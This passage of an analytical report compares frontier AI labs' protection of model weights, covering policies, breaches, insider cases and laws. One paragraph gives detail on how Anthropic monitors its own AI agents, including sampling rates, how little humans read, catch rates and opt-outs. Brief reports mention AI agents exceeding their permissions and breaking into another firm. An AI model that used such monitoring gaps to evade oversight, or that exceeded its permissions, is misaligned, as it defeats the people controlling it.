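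Anthropic's engineers use Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, in order to save staff effort. This could leave human reviewers more attention for important changes, but it also makes code review depend partly on how well Claude spots bad changes.

In the policy, Anthropic had expected security to need 5 to 10 percent of employees, and it later reported 5.2 percent. That figure included people in "security-adjacent" roles, so the company may have met the target only because it could choose whom to count. But a vaguer promise of adequate staffing would have given outsiders nothing to compare with the result.

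Anthropic also acknowledged that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It didn't publish the number of exceptions, so outsiders can't tell whether a few old systems lacked the controls or many researchers worked outside them. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and recommended improvements. Anthropic held several general security certificates, but these don't show whether a determined employee could steal a model.

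### The insiders Anthropic left out

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, so it includes a researcher who works with the model every day, even one with no skill at stealing data. ASL-3 still covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access.

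The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with resources similar to a state's, insiders working for a state, and state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. ASL-3 is therefore meant to stop attacks by hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and untargeted attacks by states.

Some controls still apply to the excluded insiders, such as the rule requiring a second person's approval, which is aimed at employees who can ask for the weights. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't promise its controls would stop these insiders. But RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with significant access, so a lab could fully satisfy ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

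The exclusion may also weaken the promise about outsiders, since criminals often break in through an employee's account. If much of the technical staff can request access to systems that process the weights, a lab that can't stop those people may also struggle to stop a criminal using one of their accounts. Hardware keys and a second approval make it harder for a criminal to take over an account and use it this way.

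Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers on the grounds that testing should confirm the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. This is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists, but less convincing for an employee, who could give the weights to someone without that expertise or post them online.

### Ten controls and no numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls for model weights. The hardware keys, second approvals, approved software and egress limits are all still there. The report also gives more detail about the controls on logins and storage:

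- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area.
- People with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour.
- Systems refuse sensitive operations that come from an unapproved network location, even if the login is valid.

The last of these protects against a common attack. After someone logs in, their computer holds a digital token that proves they did, and a thief who copies the token may not need the password or hardware key. The stolen token is much less useful if the system rejects requests from the thief's own network.

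These measures are sensible, and most are ordinary at companies that take security seriously. But Anthropic doesn't say how far they go. RAND proposed figures for outgoing data and for the number of people with access, but Anthropic's list gives neither, nor does it give the number of copies. The company has a reasonable case for keeping its cap on outgoing data secret, since a thief could plan around it, but it is harder to see how the number of people with access would help a thief.

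Anthropic describes its approved-software rule as applying to employees' devices. The description doesn't extend the rule to the servers where researchers train and study models, which run the kind of software that RAND thought would probably fail a strict review.

The same report is much more specific about how Anthropic watches its own AI agents, which write code and run commands on its systems. For more than 90 percent of employees, a second model checks at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. It flags around 10,000 of them a week. Software filters and summarises these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the full transcripts. In one test the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic also disclosed that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for reasons such as working with private user data.

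Those figures expose weaknesses, including how little a human reads in full, but they also let outsiders see how widely the company applies the control and notice if coverage falls. No comparable figures are available for the controls on human insiders. Anthropic could publish the share of staff with access to weights, or the number of exceptions it granted in a quarter, without explaining how to exploit that access or those exceptions.

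Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers as out of scope in February 2026, but its explanation had changed. In 2025 it had argued that the model wouldn't add much to what the strongest outside attackers could already do. Now it acknowledged that defending against state attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

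Anthropic went further in its August 2026 risk report. It stated that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company still excluded sophisticated insiders and states that used new chains of unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer, itself included, met the bar, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

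### What happened to the promise to resist states

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required stronger security for more capable models. The company was supposed to have at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against theft by states, before developing a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It made this commitment without having worked out the details of ASL-4.

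Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that condition. Anthropic made resisting state attackers part of its recommendations for the whole industry and moved its own security plans into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also dropped the lists of required controls, which it said it had found "overly rigid", but kept the general aim that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers.

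Anthropic has a case for the change. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a company probably can't reach it without government help. If one lab stopped work until it could resist every state while its competitors continued, the least careful labs would end up with the most capable models. A fixed list of controls can also force a company to keep one after a better one has appeared. Under version 3, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more regular information than before.

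Organisations have changed their behaviour most in response to specific demands that someone else can check. A lab that promises to be "highly protected against most attackers" decides for itself whether it has succeeded. A recommendation to the industry is easier to postpone than a condition on one company, because each lab can wait for the others. The gap in protection against states existed under both versions of Anthropic's promise, but under the older one Anthropic would eventually have had to either stop or break its promise in public.

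### The dispute over cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, had already publicly accused Anthropic of breaking the policy. He made the accusation in November 2025, and it concerned the companies whose computers run Claude.

ASL-3 was supposed to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic in AI, offer Claude through their data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines they own. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then probably extract the weights from a machine running the model. Anthropic had published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent this, and most weren't yet standard in data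 centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that, in the next year, any of the three companies would think attempting such a theft worth the risk. He didn't consider the arrangement especially reckless, but he objected that a policy means little if the company can fall short of its plain wording.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He wouldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied separately that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders.

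That answer depends on whether someone at Google or Amazon can be an Anthropic "insider". Habryka thought the word naturally meant Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors too. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broader reading, while readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and believed that most of those excluded worked at Anthropic.

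Karnofsky then added that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred instead to access to the *systems* that process them. The difference matters because a data-centre manager may be able to reach the machines without being authorised to access the weights. If the exclusion covers only people with that authorisation, ASL-3 has to stop the manager from taking the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take them, but he wasn't confident.

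Cloud companies do have defences against their own staff. Amazon designed its servers so that none of its employees can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to computers have a long history of breaking into them. Thiergart and colleagues give his point some support in their SL5 draft, noting that the makers of commercial confidential-computing chips don't claim the chips can withstand physical attacks.

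A well-informed reader and one of the people responsible for the policy disagreed about whom it covered. Their exchange doesn't establish whether a cloud provider could take the weights, because neither side published evidence about the machines that run Claude. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and that he had come to doubt whether so much detail was a good idea. The February 2026 risk report repeats the old definition almost word for word and still lists corporate spies among the attackers ASL-3 should stop. It doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

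### OpenAI's controls

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology. It doesn't use RAND's levels. If a model were on course for the next capability level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This condition is firmer than any in version 3 of Anthropic's policy, although OpenAI decides when a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are adequate.

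OpenAI described some of its controls in June 2024. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held its research models' weights, and computers in its research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses. This differs from the egress limit that RAND recommends, which caps how much data can leave. A list of approved addresses stops someone from sending weights to an unknown server, but without a cap on volume, it may not stop them from sending the file in pieces through an address on the list. OpenAI has also argued publicly for confidential computing on AI chips, which suggests that it wanted the technology but doesn't show that it had it.

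Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and restricts parts of its offices to certain employees, using turnstiles and "tented spaces". It keeps private meeting rooms separate from those that visitors can use. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, is on its board.

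The newspaper had reported in 2025 that OpenAI was also "tenting" information, so that only staff working on a new method could see or discuss it. OpenAI appears to have accepted some of the disruption this compartmentalization causes, though the reports don't show how many projects the rule covers or how often people ignore it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends security at around SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate that research.

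Google DeepMind's aims are easier to compare with an outside standard than those of the other labs. Its framework recommends SL2 for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but SL2 doesn't cover theft by insiders such as employees. Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field, and has written that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. The framework doesn't show which level Google has reached, though Google does require its employees to use hardware keys.

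Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, restricts access to a model according to its risk. If Meta judges a model to be high-risk, only a core research team may use it, and the company must protect it against theft. If the risk is critical, Meta will stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Meta promises to protect a critical-risk model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which allows it to drop a control that costs too much.

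Constantin reports that Meta now keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This restriction inconveniences people every day, which a policy alone doesn't, and it applies to executives as well as junior staff. But it mainly protects conversations, screens and whiteboards. The model weights are on servers that someone with the right login can reach from outside the building.

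xAI has disclosed least. In its August 2025 risk management framework it stated that it had security standards good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is self-attestation of the kind that US defence contractors gave. It may be true, but xAI published too little about the controls for anyone outside to judge, and the claim doesn't extend to states.

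### Hiring people who know about spies

Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. In 2025 the company set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. It told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. In its IPO filing with US regulators, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees.

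These hires are better evidence than a general promise, since they cost money and probably make some researchers uncomfortable. They also suggest that the labs take human spies seriously, which the 2023 commitments alone didn't. But the CIA and the NSA had many experts on espionage and still didn't control their own insiders. A former intelligence officer can tell a lab what it needs, but whether the lab does it depends on whether managers uphold a rule when it delays a model.

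### Reviews that put two labs near SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Reuters couldn't independently confirm the report.

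Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), she said that to improve, the labs would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, all of which could slow model development. She also thought they needed classified threat assessments and expertise from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and that the government should make them.

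Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews. It said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

This objection is serious, because someone without access can read policies and talk to people but can't test whether the egress limit works or count the forgotten copies of a model. The reviewers may have missed protections that Anthropic keeps secret. But they could equally have missed failures, like the unlocked server racks that auditors found only by visiting the NSA's machine rooms. Lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but doesn't show that it is too low.

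The rating also fits what Anthropic has published. SL3 includes employees with significant access, whom Anthropic has excluded from the attackers ASL-3 must stop. The company has conceded that its security isn't good enough against states. An outsider could rate Anthropic "at or just below SL3" from those documents alone. The published evidence on OpenAI is thinner, so the rating depends more on the two unnamed people and on Rosen.

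"Just below" is hard to interpret without seeing the reviews. A lab might miss SL3 because a few old systems lack a control, or because a hundred more people can access the weights than SL3 allows. A lab that met nearly every SL3 requirement could still be easy to steal from if the unmet one gave attackers a way in.

### Controls lab by lab

In the table, "in force" means the company has said it uses the control, "reported" means the information comes from the press, and "unknown" means the statements and reports described above don't establish whether the company uses it. No entry shows that a control covers every system or that the company maintains it.

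| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for staff | In force | Unknown | In force across Google | Unknown | Unknown |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | In force | In force in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limits on outgoing data | In force; size of cap undisclosed | Approved addresses only in 2024; volume cap unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
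| Approved-software list | In force on employee devices; research servers unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Restricted offices or projects | Unknown | Reported | Unknown | Reported | Unknown |
| Staff vetting and insider monitoring | In force; coverage undisclosed | Specialist hires reported; extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Confidential computing for weights | Studied; use unknown | Advocated; use unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
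| Published count of people with access to weights | None in its 2025 account or February 2026 list | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Protection against insiders who can reach the weights | Excluded from ASL-3 | Unknown | Recommended for models that greatly speed up AI research | Promised in general terms for high-risk models | Unknown |
| Protection against targeted attacks by states | Excluded from ASL-3; recommended for the industry | Unknown | Recommended for models that could automate AI research | Unknown | Not covered by its claim |

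## What do breaches and leaks at AI companies show about daily practice?

A breach or leak can expose what a lab's statements leave out, such as an unmonitored account or an unenforced rule. Some incidents also show a control working.

### Files that left with engineers

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company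 and then began founding another.

The original indictment, from March 2024, describes how Google found out. In early December 2023 the company noticed Ding uploading more files. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his older network activity only at the end of the month, after he had resigned and it had learned that he was presenting himself to investors in Beijing as a startup's chief executive. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China.

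Google therefore had records of the theft for more than a year before anyone examined them. A cap on outgoing data would have made little difference. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages are only 200 megabytes, and the cap in RAND's example is a gigabyte a month per researcher. Tighter compartmentalization might have reduced what he could take, although he may have needed some of the material for his job. Google said in 2024 that it had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. It doesn't appear to have published what it changed.

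xAI's case against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, is still a set of allegations. The company sued him in August 2025. Its complaint, as PPC Land reports, alleges that he uploaded confidential files to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that he had just sold about $7 million of company shares. xAI says that when it confronted him, he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

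The court issued a temporary restraining order after making a preliminary finding that xAI was likely to succeed against Li, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a federal judge has dismissed that suit twice. The judge wrote that xAI was presenting "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

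The complaint also describes Li as having access to components across xAI's entire range of technology. Such access is understandable for someone who joined when there were about 20 engineers, but early employees can easily keep it as a company grows. xAI identified the upload within five weeks, far sooner than Google did in its own case, but the files had already left the company. A court order barring a former employee from using such files can't ensure that every copy is deleted.

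### Listening in on OpenAI

attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reporting that the hacker had taken details from an online forum where employees discussed their work but hadn't reached the systems where the company built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer or partner data.

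OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how the hacker got in, so we can't tell which login control failed. Compartmentalization would have limited what a single intruder could read. OpenAI later began restricting discussion of some new methods to the people working on them, but there is no evidence that this break-in was the reason.

Other attacks on OpenAI's staff have failed. In 2024 a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China emailed employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attaching malware that could have taken screenshots and stolen data. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's security team contacted the people it thought had been targeted and found that the company's filters had blocked every message before it reached their work accounts. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes an ordinary control that worked without anyone having to spot a fake email.

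An employee allegedly made the next known attempt to listen in. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which the FBI says filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. According to the criminal complaint, he had no authority to use the room, but nearby cameras recorded him close to it about half a dozen times in September. The FBI arrested him on 9 October (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

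*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more details from the complaint. OpenAI estimated the recorder had been in place for about two days. Alfozan joined the company in July 2025 and had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership sat. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

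Whatever a jury decides, someone hid a recorder in a room where executives discussed unreleased research, and no camera covered the room. If the complaint is right, the ban on entering also depended partly on employees obeying it. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Controls on model weights would not have protected this room, because the recorder was there to capture conversations.

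### Contractors and loose keys

Labs also give access to people they don't employ. Anthropic hires outside companies whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers, and the results help train later models. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic warned it that a few of these contractors were using models their work didn't involve. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a login.

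One of the models the contractors reached was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't get the model's weights or any customer data.

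Anthropic responded quickly, but its own monitoring hadn't raised the alarm. The relevant control was the basic practice of limiting each account to the models its owner's work requires. According to attacksurfaceai, in what appears to be the same incident, the unauthorised users first reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. In March, the month before, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed the model's existence, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A check before publication could have caught both mistakes.

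API keys are a weak point elsewhere too. A hardware key protects a person's login, but an API key generally works for anyone who has a copy, and programmers sometimes accidentally publish one in their code. In 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that could query private and unreleased models. The security company GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Keys that expire automatically after a few days would have limited the damage even though the employee didn't act on the warning.

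Wiz, another security company, looked for such leaks at 50 leading private AI companies and reported in November 2025 that 65 percent had exposed working credentials on GitHub. This is vendor research, since both Wiz and GitGuardian sell tools that find leaked keys. Most of the 50 companies don't train the most capable models, and some of the keys may have opened nothing important. The figure suggests that the mistake is common, but it doesn't measure how often such a leak could lead to a serious theft.

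### Filters that were off for eleven months

In May 2025, along with the security controls for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the systems that Anthropic's contractors used to rate models. About 50,000 people had access to these systems and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models.

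According to The Next Web's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters. It had also switched off logging, so the people or programs that would normally have reviewed the traffic received none of it. Anthropic relied on its suppliers to vet the workers, but many of those suppliers couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that the filters were designed to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that one of them could probably have hired such a person.

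After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model check every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from workers Anthropic had asked to test the model's limits. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses.

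The filters were a control on misuse rather than theft, but controls on model weights could fail in the same way. Anthropic had built and announced the filters, and they worked on most traffic, but they had never covered the contractors' systems. A weekly test from a contractor's account, using a request the filters should block, would have exposed the problem in May 2025. Adoption has to include upkeep because, without regular tests, a company can't tell a working control from one that someone has switched off.

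The gap also made Anthropic's public statements wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that didn't cover the contractors' systems. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery had made it think other, similar problems were more likely.

In another case that July, Anthropic discovered that an outside company's test environment, which it had believed was cut off from the internet, was connected. It checked only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to. AI agents have also exceeded their permissions inside labs, so insider risk now includes software as well as people.

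### What Anthropic strengthened, and what Cathedral found

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its protection, and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

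Postponing products to improve security is better evidence of commitment than a policy, because the company gives up something valuable. The changes Anthropic made also show what it hadn't finished earlier. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing connections that hadn't been approved, and retired old configurations and shared services.

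Anthropic had announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Blocking unapproved connections is a different measure, but Anthropic still needed it a year later, which implies that at least some clusters had been more open than necessary. Anthropic also didn't say how many accounts had permanent access before or after the reduction, so outsiders can't check that reduction the way auditors checked the NSA's.

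That October the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems, under a scheme that lets outside researchers test those systems and report what they find. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral says the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

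Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights were never exposed. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

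The two companies disagree about what this means. In its draft report, Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies and argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the scheme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

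Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and benefits from a famous victim, while Anthropic benefits if the break-in looks minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Washington Post*'s request. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting, adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

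If Anthropic's account is accurate, its own software withstood several days of attack, and the separation between its office systems and its model weights held. This is consistent with the focus of the spring effort, since the results Anthropic listed all concerned its own infrastructure. But research insights tend to collect in Slack messages about advanced models, and a supplier's software was connected closely enough to expose those messages.

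### Who noticed, and who tells

The table compares how long each problem lasted before the company discovered it.

| Incident | Control that was missing or partial | Time until the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Review of records of outgoing files | About 19 months from the first upload |
| Li at xAI (alleged) | Limits on one engineer's access | Under five weeks |
| Hacker in OpenAI's forum | Unknown; compartmentalization would have limited the loss | Unknown |
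| Recorder at OpenAI | Camera in the room; possibly enforcement of who could enter | About two days |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | Limits on which models an account could reach | Several weeks, then an outside tip |
| Anthropic's filters | Tests that they covered all traffic | Eleven months |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Limits on what suppliers' software could expose | Monitoring flagged some of it before Cathedral's report |

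None of the missing controls required new research. In most of these cases the company already had the control somewhere, but it didn't cover the right room, supplier or account, or nobody looked at what it recorded. The long delays also matter for model weights, because a thief with 19 months could take the weights out despite an egress limit that seems tight over a few days.

These incidents can't be used to rank the labs, because a lab that neither looked for problems nor reported them would have a cleaner record than Anthropic. Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes long risk reports that describe its own failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) thanks the company for revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, and says that mistakes at least as bad were to be expected. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 break-in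 only because somebody told a newspaper.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are also selective. They tend to involve people who joined a competitor, started a company or left physical evidence. As with the intelligence agencies, the record leaves out undetected spies and foiled attempts, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it.

### Has anyone stolen a closed model?

As of early December 2026, no leading lab has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a model it meant to keep closed. The same was true a year earlier. In the cases of the recorder, the contractors' access and Cathedral's test, the companies specifically said that they had no sign of stolen weights or that nobody had reached the weights.

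No theft of model weights has been confirmed, perhaps partly because the protections work. Weights are large, and the labs guard them more closely than salaries or chat messages. But a foreign state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the CIA learned of its loss only when WikiLeaks announced it. A lab might also discover a theft and not disclose it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence against a theft by criminals, who would probably sell or publish what they took, but very little evidence against one by a capable intelligence service.

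Smaller companies have fared worse. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generating tools, and the weights of its image models were soon circulating online.

Other leaks required no break-in because the company had deliberately shared the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it publicly. That July, Meta offered the next version for anyone to download. In early 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Once a company has handed out copies, its access rules no longer protect them, and secrecy depends on the least careful recipient.

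## Who outside the labs can make them adopt these controls?

Outsiders learn about most failures at AI labs only when a lab, a court or a newspaper reveals them. In other industries, outside pressure changed companies' behaviour most when it combined a specific requirement, an independent check and serious consequences for failing. By December 2026 AI labs faced new laws, public pledges and resident assessors, and some also had to answer to insurers and stock-market investors. None of these fully combines all three for protecting model weights, though the European Union's rules come closest.

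### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Three sets of rules require AI labs to do something about the security of their models.

| Law | Requirement on security | Enforced by | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan that covers unreleased weights, and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
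| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the code lists measures | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 leaves the choice of controls to the lab. It requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the document as a template for labs. One subject is how the lab protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". A lab therefore has to address insiders, but it could obey the law by publishing an undemanding plan and following it.

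The plan has some legal force. A lab may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its plan, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. But no outsider has to inspect the controls. The law's reporting rule for stolen weights also covers only thefts that result in death or injury, so it would not require a lab to report that a foreign state had copied a model and used it quietly.

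The penalty is small compared with the cost of strong security. In the earlier invented example of the Gordon–Loeb model, a lab that spent what was best for society would be about $850 million worse off than one that spent what was best for itself. A $1 million fine would hardly affect that choice. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would match the $850 million for a lab with a yearly turnover of about $28 billion, but only if the lab was sure it would be caught and fined the maximum.

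The EU code of practice is also more specific about security. It is voluntary, but signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to METR's template, the code calls for encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and guarding against insider threats. These requirements don't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Signatories must also state which attackers their measures should stop, and must include insiders. Anthropic's policy leaves out employees who can reach the weights, so it would be hard to reconcile with the code unless other measures covered those employees.

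The code doesn't require a specific security level. METR's template suggests reaching RAND's SL3 before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, but notes that the code doesn't prescribe this. Signatories can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures. Meta refused to sign but still has to meet the AI Act's general requirement of adequate cybersecurity. Labs send reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, which can also demand documents and run its own evaluations of them. These powers would help it find a weak policy, but finding an unlocked server rack or a forgotten copy of the weights usually takes a visit.

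Regulators don't appear to have penalised any lab under these laws for poor protection of its weights. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents at another firm, but that case concerns harm the agents did to others. New York's law has yet to take effect, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago.

### Pentagon contracts

In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to write security rules for companies that supply it with AI. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights, source code and training methods. The rules must address theft, and the strictest must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems, which include its classified networks. These rules could become the most demanding requirement on any lab.

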